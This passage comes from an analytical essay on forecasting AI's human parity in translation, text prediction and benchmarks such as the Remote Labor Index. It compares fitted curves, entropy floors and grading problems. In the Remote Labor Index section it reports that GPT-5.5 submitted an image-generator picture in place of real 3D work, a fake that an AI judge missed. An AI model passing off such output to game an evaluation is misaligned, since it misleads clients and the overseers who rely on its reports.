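As before, the curves agree much more closely when the parity line is further from the limit. At 1.5 seconds, the straight line, the logistic and the four exponentials all give dates between late 2024 and late 2027. In 2022, a forecaster who defined parity as the time needed to correct an ordinary colleague's ordinary translation could have published a fairly firm date. Translated instead based its parity line on a colleague who makes no mistakes, and for that line the forecast date depends more on the choice of curve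 than on the data.

### After 2022

A measurement from 2026 would help considerably in choosing between the curves, since the straight line gives 1.1 seconds for the middle of the year and the exponentials give about 1.5. Translated's later statements don't include one. Trombetti (2023) told a committee of the Italian parliament that within this decade, in the main languages, almost none of the company's translators would be able to improve on the machine's work, but he gave no new figure. His forecast also uses a third definition of parity, stricter than the other two. OKdiario, a Spanish news site, was still repeating the figure of about 2 seconds in March 2026.

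The only later evidence consists of descriptions, and they conflict. *Translation and the Limits of Today's AI* (2025), Translated's announcement of a conference talk, says the talk will explain why recent improvements are slowing even as models grow larger and more expensive. Scaleway's *Insights from ai-PULSE 2025*, on the same conference, adds that Trombetti blamed the models' architecture more than a lack of data or compute. Yet Translated's *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, which also dates from the period of its newer language model, Lara, still refers to a linear decline over more than a decade.

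The admission of a slowdown favours the curves that bend. The lack of a newly published average also favours them, but weakly. If the straight line were right, the average would now, in December 2026, be within a tenth of a second of parity, and the company would have every reason to publish a number so close to its own milestone.

Translated's plans for Lara would have been a good test of the company's resource argument. Translated's *The Power of Languages* reports that the company trained the model with 1.2 million graphics-processor hours and planned to use 20 million in 2025. If saving each second requires 63 times the resources, a 17-fold increase should take about 0.7 seconds off the average almost at once. Under exponential decay towards zero, the fall would be about 0.4 seconds from a level of 1.6. A published series covering 2025 and 2026 could distinguish these predictions, provided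 that the company used the planned computing time and translators switched to the new model promptly.

### Parity as a statistical test

Most claims of human parity in translation come from a single comparison instead of a trend, and such claims have long disappointed people. In 1954, researchers gave the first public demonstration of machine translation, the Georgetown experiment, and said they needed at most five years to perfect translation from Russian into English.

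The best-known modern claim of human parity is Microsoft's, made in 2018 for translation between Chinese and English. Warner's feature quotes the researchers' definition, under which a machine has reached parity if human judges' scores for its translations show no statistically significant difference from their scores for human translations of the same text. This definition has the merit of being exact, and it allows for mistakes by human translators.

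The weakness of this definition is that a forecaster can get an earlier date for parity by collecting less data, because a smaller test is more likely to miss a real difference, which then counts as parity. Suppose judges choosing between a machine's translation and a person's truly prefer the machine's 45% of the time. With 100 judgements, the usual 5% significance test will miss the difference about 83% of the time. With 1,000 judgements, it will miss it only about 11% of the time.

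The remedy is to set in advance the largest difference that counts as parity, and to require the whole confidence interval to lie within that margin, so that a small test cannot establish parity. If the margin is 5 points either side of 50%, a test needs nearly 400 judgements for its 95% interval to fit, and more in practice, because the observed share will seldom be exactly 50%.

The most influential reply to Microsoft came from researchers at the University of Zurich, who found that judges rated human and machine translations about equally when they saw isolated sentences. When they saw whole documents, their preference for the machine's version fell from 50% to 37%. The machine's errors were in how sentences fit together, such as inconsistent terms and references, which judges can't see in a single sentence. Time to edit includes the work of fixing these errors, because translators correct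 whole jobs for real clients.

ModernMT similarly complains on its blog that Google's 2016 claims rested on a few hundred news sentences and the opinions of amateurs. ModernMT is a competitor, but the complaint is sound. Christopher Kurz, who manages translation at the wind-turbine maker ENERCON, told Warner that machine translations should meet the same standards as human ones, including following the client's style guide.

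Translated also has a quality test, separate from time to edit. In the Slator interview, Trombetti defined a stricter form of singularity as fewer than five minor errors per thousand words, delivered within half a second and at a thousandth of the cost of human translation. By the company's count at the time, raw machine output had about 50 errors per thousand words. A top translator's review cut that to about 10, and a second review cut it to 5. Translated later reported a rate of 2.4 for Lara. On errors alone, the company met its threshold some years before the date given by its straight-line extrapolation of time to edit.

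The same model did much worse under another test. For Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, three professional translators judged each of 2,700 translated sentences without knowing which system had produced it. At least two of the three accepted Lara's version as suitable for professional use 65% of the time, against 54–58% for the other systems. An error rate of 2.4 per thousand words would put a mistake in about one of every 21 sentences of 20 words, yet the judges rejected about one in three. Translated compared Lara's error rate with that of human translators on chats, reviews and product descriptions, whereas the acceptance test used sentences from tourism, finance and technology. Even so, a gap that large means that a translation needs much more than an absence of errors to be judged "suitable for professional use".

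The main independent contest is WMT, a yearly conference whose organisers have people evaluate competing systems on fresh texts. On a Slator podcast about the 2025 results, the researcher Tom Kocmi said the test material now includes literary text, social media posts, error-ridden speech transcripts and passages an algorithm picked for their difficulty. Systems show far more weaknesses on these texts than on those from earlier years. Kocmi also called claims of human parity unreliable, because the human translators in these comparisons get tired, work under time pressure and may not post-edit. Their output is an unreliable standard for parity, and is worse than what a good translator would deliver to a client.

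Translated used the 2025 test to launch its latest model, Lara 3. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports that the model came first in blind human evaluations on the test, narrowly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and clearly ahead of Google and DeepL. This ranking compares machines only with one another, so it doesn't show how far they are from a professional translator. Translated has said it will release the full results and its method so that others can repeat the evaluation on their own texts.

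Making the test harder every year keeps it useful for ranking systems but makes it unsuitable for extrapolation. If machines trail people by ten points one year and by ten points the next on harder text, they have improved, but a curve through the two gaps would be flat. Estimating the date of parity from these evaluations would require running each year's systems on the same texts, with the same judges and with human translators working under normal conditions.

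## Case: language-model loss and human-level text prediction

In 2020, soon after OpenAI published its language model GPT-3, a commenter on a web forum estimated that such models would match people at predicting text in about 2027 by one method and 2038 by another. The forecast had an unusually good basis for projecting the models' error, which follows a smooth curve across many orders of magnitude of compute. But the human level was a guess, and the formula set no lower limit on error.

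### The loss and its floor

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. GPT-3's loss on WebText, a collection of web pages, was about 1.73 nats (the unit for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits), so the geometric mean of p was 18%. The exponential of the loss is the perplexity. GPT-3's perplexity was 5.6, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice among 5.6 equally likely tokens.

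Even a perfect predictor would have a loss above zero, because writers can continue a sentence in more than one way. The loss splits into two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The entropy is the unpredictability of the text itself and forms the floor. The divergence is the excess, which better models can reduce.

Nobody can measure the floor directly, because that would take the true probability of every continuation, and a long passage usually occurs only once. Any model's loss is an upper bound on the floor. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) put the loss of the best models of the day at 4.55 bits a word on a large news corpus, at least 0.89 bits above the floor. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used a language model to get 2.56 nats a token on different text. That is higher than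 GPT-3's loss of 1.73 on WebText, so a figure from one collection is a poor guide to another.

The floor also depends on how much preceding text the predictor is given. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports the loss per character of four small models as the context grows. On web text, the loss was still falling slowly at about 10,000 characters, with no sign of a plateau. This is consistent with an old conjecture that the entropy per character eventually vanishes, but doesn't prove it. The loss on poetry did seem to reach a plateau. The floor for web text could therefore be almost anywhere below the best loss so far.

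### From guessing games to a human score

Claude Shannon used people to estimate the entropy of English because, as *Statistical Patterns in Written Language* (2014) explains, every speaker implicitly knows a great deal about the statistics of the language. In his 1951 experiment, a person saw a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses.

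If q₁ is the share of letters guessed on the first attempt, q₂ the share on the second, and so on, the entropy in bits lies between

Σ i·(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁)·log₂ i and −Σ qᵢ·log₂ qᵢ

The upper bound holds because an identical guesser could rebuild the text from the list of guess counts, so the text cannot contain more information than the list. The lower bound is the entropy of the most predictable text that could have produced those counts, assuming the guesser always tried the letters in the best order. If a guesser needs one attempt for 80% of letters, two for 10%, three for 5% and four for 5%, the entropy is between 0.5 and 1.02 bits per letter.

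That range is wide because a guesser ranks the letters but doesn't say how likely each one is. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out that the game therefore gives bounds rather than a direct estimate. Later experimenters narrowed the range by asking people to bet on the next letter.

*A New Look at the Classical Entropy of Written English* (2009) gives Shannon's own bounds for passages of 100 letters as 0.6 and 1.3 bits a letter, and also cites an estimate of 1.46 from data compression. At about 4.5 characters a token, Shannon's range is roughly 1.9 to 4.1 nats a token. GPT-3's loss of 1.73 was already just below it. GPT-3 saw far more than 100 letters of context, but its loss should still have cast doubt on the assumption that people were well ahead.

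The human perplexity figure that circulated in 2020 came from a widely cited presentation, which listed about 12 per word for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the 12 to a 2017 study in which people rated how human various sentences looked. Its researchers fitted a cubic curve to the ratings of a few small models and extended it far beyond the data, to the rating that real human text received. The human parity line was therefore itself an extrapolation, made with a type of curve that is unreliable outside its data. The 12 and the 20.5 also came from different texts.

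### Extending GPT-3's curve

The models' curve rested on much more. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss follows a power law in model size, in data and in compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, plotted such a curve for GPT-3 and its smaller versions:

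L = 2.57·C^(−0.048)

Here C is training compute in petaflop-days (one is 8.64 × 10^19 operations). GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives the loss of 1.73.

The forum forecaster assumed that the human level was about half of this, 0.86, and solved

2.57·(3.64 × 1000x)^(−0.048) = 0.86

for x, the multiple of GPT-3's compute. The answer is about 2.2 million. The exponent is so small that a thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 28%.

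The forecaster first estimated the date by assuming that the compute of the largest AI projects would keep doubling every 3.4 months. About 22 doublings take 6.3 years, which gives 2027. The second estimate used cost. GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million, so a model with 2.2 million times the compute would have cost on the order of $10 trillion in 2020. If the cost of a given performance halves every 16 months, the model would cost $1 billion in 2038. This date also depends on the budget, since a developer willing to spend $10 billion could train the model in 2033.

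The assumption about human performance matters even more. Halving GPT-3's loss takes 2.2 million times the compute, while halving its perplexity to 2.8, which corresponds to a loss of 1.04, takes 43,000 times. If people's advantage on WebText matched the dubious perplexity ratio of 12 to 20.5, their loss would be 1.19, and 2,200 times the compute would be enough.

### What a floor does to the forecast

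The formula has no floor, so its loss eventually falls to any level. To see what a floor changes, keep GPT-3's loss at 1.73 and its slope at that point, where a tenfold increase in compute takes about 0.19 off the loss. With a floor E, the power law applies only to the excess, and its exponent has to be larger to give the same slope:

β = 0.083 / (1.73 − E)

compute multiple = [(1.73 − E) / (0.86 − E)]^(1/β)

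With a floor of 0.5, for example, the excess is 1.23 and β is 0.0675. The excess must shrink by a factor of 3.4 to reach its parity value of 0.36, which takes about 80 million times the compute.

The table also converts these multiples to years from mid-2020, using the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI reports. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, which is much slower than the forecaster's doubling time of 3.4 months.

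| Curve through GPT-3's loss | Compute needed for a loss of 0.86 | Years at 5× a year | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in log-compute | 36,000 times | 6.5 | Early 2027 |
| Power law, no floor | 2 million times | 9.1 | 2029 |
| Power law, floor 0.5 | 80 million times | 11.3 | Late 2031 |
| Power law, floor 0.7 | 10 billion times | 14.4 | Late 2034 |
| Power law, floor 0.8 | 2 × 10^13 times | 19.1 | 2039 |
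| Power law, floor 0.85 | 4 × 10^20 times | 29.5 | About 2050 |
| Power law, floor 0.86 or higher | Never | Never | Never |

All of these curves have the same height and slope at GPT-3, so results from the next model or two would hardly distinguish them. The growth rate of compute affects the answer less than the floor does. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that rate is fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives 10.5 to 8.1 years for the curve with no floor.

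The conversion counts only raw compute. If better algorithms add another factor of 3.5 a year, as the work on compute slowdowns described earlier estimates, the no-floor curve reaches 0.86 after 5.1 years and the curve with a floor of 0.8 after 10.7. Recent models make raw compute seem an especially poor guide. The largest known training run, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, which is about 320 times GPT-3's compute. That count includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Under the 2020 formula, 320 times the compute would lower the loss only from 1.73 to 1.31.

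### The Hoffmann formula

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, gave an early reason to doubt that loss follows a power law without a floor. It found that smaller models' losses fell roughly on a straight line on logarithmic axes, but Gopher's was noticeably off it. The paper suggested that either Gopher was under-trained or the power law broke down at that scale.

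Three months later, DeepMind researchers published a formula that allows for both. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor and should correspond to the entropy of natural text. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite training data. More parameters shrink only the second term, so the loss of a huge model trained on too little data stays well above E. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than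 four times its training data, and used the same compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, confirming that Gopher had been under-trained.

Training compute is roughly 6ND operations. When a developer divides it optimally between N and D, the formula becomes a power law in compute with a floor (the curve M2 from the held-out tests), and the loss above the floor falls with exponent αβ/(α + β).

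The formula's constants were less certain than they looked. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit described the points poorly, and its optimizer had stopped too early because the researchers had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The early stop also made the reported interval on one exponent implausibly narrow, at 0.454 to 0.455. Estimating the exponent that precisely would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the refit on 115 points and found an interval more than forty times as wide as the reported one. It did not change the main advice to scale parameters and data together.

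The next table shows what the refit did to the floor. The last three rows follow from the two sets of constants.

| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E, nats a token | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Predicted loss of Chinchilla | 1.92 | 1.97 |
| Chinchilla's excess over the floor | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Compute needed to halve the excess | 88 times | 49 times |

The two fits differ by only 0.05 on Chinchilla's loss, but by nearly a third on how much of it better models could remove.

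These floors apply to DeepMind's training text and cannot be used directly in the WebText calculation, but their share of the total loss is informative. For a model with GPT-3's parameters and data, both fits predict a loss of about 2.0, of which the floor makes up 86% to 90%. If the floor made up the same share of GPT-3's loss of 1.73, the WebText floor would be about 1.5, far above the assumed human level of 0.86, and the entry in the earlier table should be "never". However, E is the loss at which the fit levels off for one model design with a limited context, which is not quite the entropy of language. Scheibner and colleagues' results suggest that a longer context lowers it.

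### The Direct Approach

The forum forecast treated people as predictors of text, with a loss of their own. But people also wrote the text, so a model at the floor would imitate them perfectly. Epoch AI's Direct Approach starts from this and needs no human loss. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) ask how close to the floor a model must come before a judge can no longer tell its writing from a person's within a given length of text.

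An ideal judge, who knows the probabilities of both the human and the model, gains a little evidence from every token. On average, this evidence is the model's excess loss, D. To become 90% confident from even odds, the judge needs a log-odds of ln 9 = 2.2, or 1.76 on average after allowing for the one time in ten that the judge settles on the wrong answer. Real judges miss most of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide their rate of learning by a slowdown factor S. The number of tokens a human judge needs is then

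k = 1.76·S / D

Chinchilla has an excess of 0.23, so an ideal judge would need about 8 tokens. A human judge with a slowdown of 53 would need about 400 tokens, or around 300 words.

The choice of k sets the parity line. Epoch AI tied it to the length of a scientific paper, on the reasoning that a model whose papers pass for a scientist's can do a scientist's job, and that automating science would transform the economy. Its main inputs were these:

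| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, with added uncertainty | Published fit |
| k, tokens a judge needs | 80% interval from 2,000 to 222,000 | Internal poll, anchored to about 5,600 tokens in a paper |
| Slowdown S | Median 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of 10 and 290 | Internal poll |
| Algorithms, hardware and spending | Past trends, each with a limit | Earlier estimates and polls |

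The middle of the interval for k is about 21,000 tokens. With a slowdown of 53, that requires an excess of 0.0044, which takes roughly 6 × 10^34 operations to reach using Hoffmann and colleagues' constants. Epoch AI treats this kind of figure as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate reasoning that takes less computation than imitating human text. It therefore reduced the distance from 10^25 operations by two-sevenths on a logarithmic scale, which turns 10^35 into about 10^32.

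Combined with the projected growth in compute, the model gave a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The 10th percentile was 2025 and the 90th was 2084. Epoch AI revised several inputs in 2023 and early 2024. One revision removed the assumption that transformative AI would certainly arrive this century. Epoch AI also said the output was not its researchers' overall view.

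The approach cleverly makes a forecaster say what a given loss would mean in practice, but the date depends heavily on inputs that nobody has measured. The excess falls so slowly with compute that doubling k, or halving S, multiplies the compute needed by about 88. Moving S from its 15th to its 85th percentile changes the requirement by a factor of 3 billion, or nearly 14 years of growth at fivefold per year. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 200, to 3 × 10^32 operations. Epoch AI's published forecast uses the older constants.

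The parity line is also only 0.0044 above the floor, about a seventh of the standard error of E in the refit (0.03), so nobody could confirm from a model's loss that it had reached parity.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant but raised several objections. The formula has many adjustable constants, and E seems to be another, since it can be estimated only along with the others. The derivation assumes that the statistics of language are stable, which may fail for a text that reports a new discovery. Judges who know that they learn slowly could correct for it. Sempere also objected that a model might write almost perfectly but give itself away with a rare, obvious mistake. The formula assumes that evidence accumulates in small steps, so such a mistake would end the test much earlier than the formula predicts.

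Barnett and Besiroglu listed most of the large uncertainties themselves and proposed ways to reduce them. To measure S, volunteers could read a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a machine had written it. Researchers could also apply the method to games such as chess and Go, and compare the predicted compute with the compute that mastery required. Without such results, the Direct Approach is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for predicting a date.

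### People as predictors

In Shlegeris and colleagues' first experiment, 60 participants read random passages of web text and made 18,530 guesses at the next token. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same dataset. A model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice hardly helped, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap came from the awkward way models split words into tokens, and it narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words.

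Accuracy does not measure how confident a predictor is, so the researchers ran a second experiment to estimate human perplexity. Because people cannot state probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, participants saw two candidates, the real next token and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and gave odds on which was real. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated that people's loss was worse than that of GPT-2-small, which has 117 million parameters.

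The estimate of human loss is very uncertain. It rests on 120 passages, participants could choose only among eleven odds, and some found the scoring confusing, so part of their poor result reflects difficulty using probabilities. The method also understates every predictor's loss, by up to half a bit in the team's checks, but the models beat people by more than that, so the ranking is much more certain than the estimate of human loss.

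OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, so by this measure language models had reached human parity before the forum forecast. The forecaster looked for the crossing after GPT-3, but it had already happened by GPT-2. Today's frontier models must be much further ahead, although nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with them.

### Why equal prediction is not equal ability

GPT-2 predicted text better than people but wrote much worse than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, whereas a predictor has to estimate how likely each plausible one is. They add that prediction benefits from knowledge that has little to do with coherence, such as how often rare names appear. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model can beat people at guessing the next token and still plan poorly, and that its advantage may come partly from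 storing more facts.

Ability can also rise a great deal while the loss barely changes. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss measures the raw model, before the reinforcement learning in which it learns to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news article from 凤凰网, reports his examples from OpenAI's models. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149.

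Loss can still forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, as Kaplan agrees. Pachocki goes further and treats it as a key measure of progress. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures, which put log-perplexity at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

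This replaces the human parity line with a threshold taken from what earlier models could do at a given loss. It avoids having to measure people, but the threshold is specific to one company's test. Cotra and Denain describe how OpenAI measured these losses on text from its own codebase, so a value of 0.76 there can't be compared with the 0.86 that the forum forecaster set for WebText. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the same limitation between laboratories, where only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

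The date still depends on which trend continues. A loss of 0.76 is 0.06 above the upper end of Pachocki's window. Closing that gap would take under five months at the rate OpenAI's loss has fallen since February 2026, or almost three years at the rate of the preceding years.

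## Case: benchmark scores

A model's loss can help predict its test scores. Tests are a practical measure of parity because people can take them too. Finnveden's 2020 essay, *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, related loss to test scores for the eight models in the GPT-3 paper.

### From GPT-3's loss to its test scores

Finnveden sorted the results into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension and arithmetic. He rescaled the scores in each category to run from 0 to 1, using the formula given earlier to correct for guessing, but the maximum was a rough estimate. Where a human score existed, he set the maximum about five points above it. He had no good data for translation, and guessed a maximum of 55% on BLEU, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference translation.

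This choice puts the parity line close to the ceiling. If people score 90% on a four-option test, the maximum is 95% and the human level on the rescaled axis is (90 − 25)/(95 − 25), or 93%. If people score 80% on a two-option test, the human level on that axis is 86%.

He used the logarithm of the loss, instead of model size, for the horizontal axis. All eight models had trained on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, which made them unusually good for their size. A plot against size would therefore have understated the gains from scaling. Plotting against loss avoids this problem if models with the same loss do equally well on the benchmarks, however they reached it. He converted loss to compute using the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues.

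He extrapolated the scores with straight lines and with logistic curves running from 0 to 1. He didn't fit straight lines to arithmetic and word unscrambling, because their scores had stayed flat across the smaller models and then risen sharply. He also weighted every category equally in the average, since arithmetic had ten benchmarks and its late jump would otherwise have made overall progress appear to accelerate. He distrusted the straight lines above 90% and suspected that the logistic curves were too pessimistic.

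He concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought models would more likely than not reach them with 100,000 to a million times GPT-3's compute, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better software and cheaper hardware could cut that to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. If compute grows fivefold a year, going from a thousand times GPT-3's compute to 100,000 or a million times would take about three or four years.

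### PaLM, PaLM-2 and GPT-4

Two years later Google published results for PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model trained on 780 billion tokens. Finnveden (2022), in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, placed them on the old chart, with S-curves fitted only to the GPT-3 models. Google had not reported PaLM's loss on GPT-3's text, so he inferred it from the model's size and data.

The average of all the categories fell right on the S-curve, but the individual categories fit it less closely. PaLM beat the forecast on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and matched it on common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension. It fell short on answering factual questions, completing passages and working out what a pronoun refers to. Finnveden put little weight on the average because the categories could be combined in other, equally arbitrary ways. He also considered a result on the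 curve slightly disappointing, because PaLM should have benefited from two years of better methods that the forecast had left out.

In 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, and replaced the old scaling law with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, which implied faster progress for the same compute. PaLM-2's size was known only from a press leak, which was consistent with about 4 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 operations of efficiently used compute. Its average score fell between the values the S-curves gave for those two figures. GPT-4 had scores on only four of the more than twenty benchmarks. It did better than forecast on grade-school science questions, worse on pronouns and on reading with arithmetic, and as forecast on everyday common sense. The average was again on the curve, or a little below it after allowing for better methods.

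The S-curves therefore predicted the average well across roughly a 60-fold increase in compute, from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Finnveden's worry that they would be too pessimistic did not come true. But his check on PaLM used only the S-curves, and he never tested the straight lines on results that weren't used to fit them, so he didn't show that S-curves predict better. The two families also differ most above 80 or 90%, and PaLM's scores gave little information about that range. After the 2023 update, Finnveden estimated from the curves that reaching 90% of the maximum would take about ten times more compute, and reaching 95% about a thousand times more. Going from 90% to 95% would therefore take about a hundredfold increase, and the human level on his scale could be below 90% or above 95%.

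### How well loss predicts accuracy

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested the same idea more formally. It fitted S-curves that predict score from loss, then tested them on held-out models with the lowest loss. Total scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, were fairly predictable. Epoch AI used curves with few constants because each task had only tens of results.

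A benchmark's total score is easier to predict than its scores on individual tasks. Some tasks improve early and others late, some smoothly and others in a jump, and a total over many tasks smooths out these differences. This smoothing helped Finnveden, and it helps anyone forecasting a parity date for a whole benchmark. For a single skill, such as arithmetic in 2020, the scores may be flat, and a forecaster can't tell from them when the jump will come.

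The link also depends on the training data, the text used to measure loss, and how the questions are posed, all of which can differ between models. Changing any of these can alter the shape of the relation, and can even turn a falling trend into a rising one. Reinforcement learning disrupts the link more severely, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o with o1 shows. Reinforcement learning hardly mattered for a 2020 forecast, because pretraining supplied nearly all of a model's ability. On Finnveden's chart today, o1 would be far above any curve fitted to its predecessors.

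One way around this is to replace loss with a general ability score built from other benchmarks, as Pimpale and colleagues did. Researchers who tried this on public models found that abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed a smooth S-curve, and that they could predict these abilities from models weaker than Llama 2 7B. They also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps) from models weaker than GPT-3.5.

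### The Remote Labor Index

Most of the benchmarks in Finnveden's chart are now close to their ceilings. The Remote Labor Index started near its floor and is now in the middle of its range, where a forecast is most useful. Mazeika et al. introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, which represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. Human evaluators compare each piece of AI work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

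In October 2025 the best AI agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Those scores correspond to about 6 and 99 of the 240 projects.

The projects stayed the same in between, but the test conditions changed. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 tests of three models, including Claude Fable 5, which scored 15.8%, compared with the previous record of 4.17%. The newer models could operate a full desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, and had up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics processor when a task needed one. A second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project because its tokens cost more, while the other two models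 had $50.

Some of the rise in scores comes from better tools and bigger budgets. That is acceptable in a forecast of when AI will be able to do this work, because real users get the better tools too. But if the improvement in tools was a one-off, extrapolating a fitted curve will wrongly repeat the gain every year.

Grading matters more than the set-up. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on older models until its overall success rate for them matched the 3.3% from human evaluators. On newer models, the judge gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, against 6.3% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 18.8%, against 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but inflated the newest scores by a factor of two to three. It missed fakes that it could have caught only by opening the files in the right software. GPT-5.5, for instance, submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with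 an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model. A score of 41% from such a judge could correspond to 14–18% from people, so a forecaster should join two figures into one series only if people graded both.

Missing projects can also distort a score. Fable 5's first published figure was 16.1%, but US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. If it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%. The difference is small here but would be large if the missing projects were mostly of one kind.

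### Four curves through two scores

The next table extends four curves through the 2.5% score, dated 30 October 2025, and the 41.3% score, dated 9 November 2026, on the assumption that the two are comparable. It also gives each curve's value for February and June 2026, when Anthropic released the two models that set records in between, with scores of 4.2% and 15.8%.

| Curve | February 2026 (actual 4.2%) | June 2026 (actual 15.8%) | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% |
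|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth of the score | 5% | 13% | Early December 2026 | February 2027 |
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 6% | 15% | Mid-December 2026 | August 2027 |
| Linear | 13% | 25% | Early February 2027 | February 2028 |
| Exponential decay of the failure rate | 15% | 28% | Early March 2027 | Mid-2030 |

The curves reach 50% within about three months of one another, but their dates for 90% span more than three years. At the latest score, the exponential is rising by 113 points a year, the logistic by 78, the straight line by 38 and the decay curve by 29. Because 50% is less than nine points away, this fourfold difference in speed only changes the time to reach it from one month to four. The 90% line is 49 points away, and on the way there the exponential speeds up while the logistic and the decay curve slow down.

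The exponential and the logistic fit the two scores in between best. Both are within three points of the actual results, while the other two curves are nine to twelve points too high. If Fable 5's score is dated to early July, when news of it spread, instead of to its release in June, the exponential fits better than the logistic. Even then, the exponential isn't a good forecast for 90%, because it passes 100% in early March 2027.

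The logistic is the best single choice of the four, but these results are all from the lower half of its range. The failure rate did not shrink by a constant share from the start, but the results can't show whether it will begin to do so now, which could happen if a minority of the projects are much harder for AI than the rest. The Center for AI Safety mentions transcribing music and playtesting a real-time game as jobs that a professional can do quickly but AI still can't do. Hard projects like these would put the date for 90% between the logistic's 2027 and the decay curve's 2030.

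A ceiling below 100% would also delay the projected dates. If human evaluators would reject 5% of the work however good it was, the logistic would reach 90% in late October 2027 and the decay curve in spring 2031. Sampling error matters less. The score of 41.3% on 240 projects has a standard error of about three points, and moving the score two standard errors either way shifts the logistic date by less than two months.

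A single model, Fable 5.2, has more influence than any of this. In Anthropic's announcement, both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score about 21%. If a forecaster used 21% as the November score, the logistic curve would reach 90% in May 2028 and the straight line in September 2030. Extrapolating from two points means treating the latest release as typical, but Fable 5.2 may have been an unusually large step.

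By May 2027, one new record should make it clearer which curve fits, because the logistic predicts a score of 78%, the straight line 60% and the decay curve 54%.

### Which line is parity?

Whether parity on the Remote Labor Index is months or years away depends on what the evaluators are asked. The Center for AI Safety describes the score both as the share of projects on which the AI's work is as good as the professional's and as a measure of whether a paying client would accept the work, and these descriptions lead to different parity lines.

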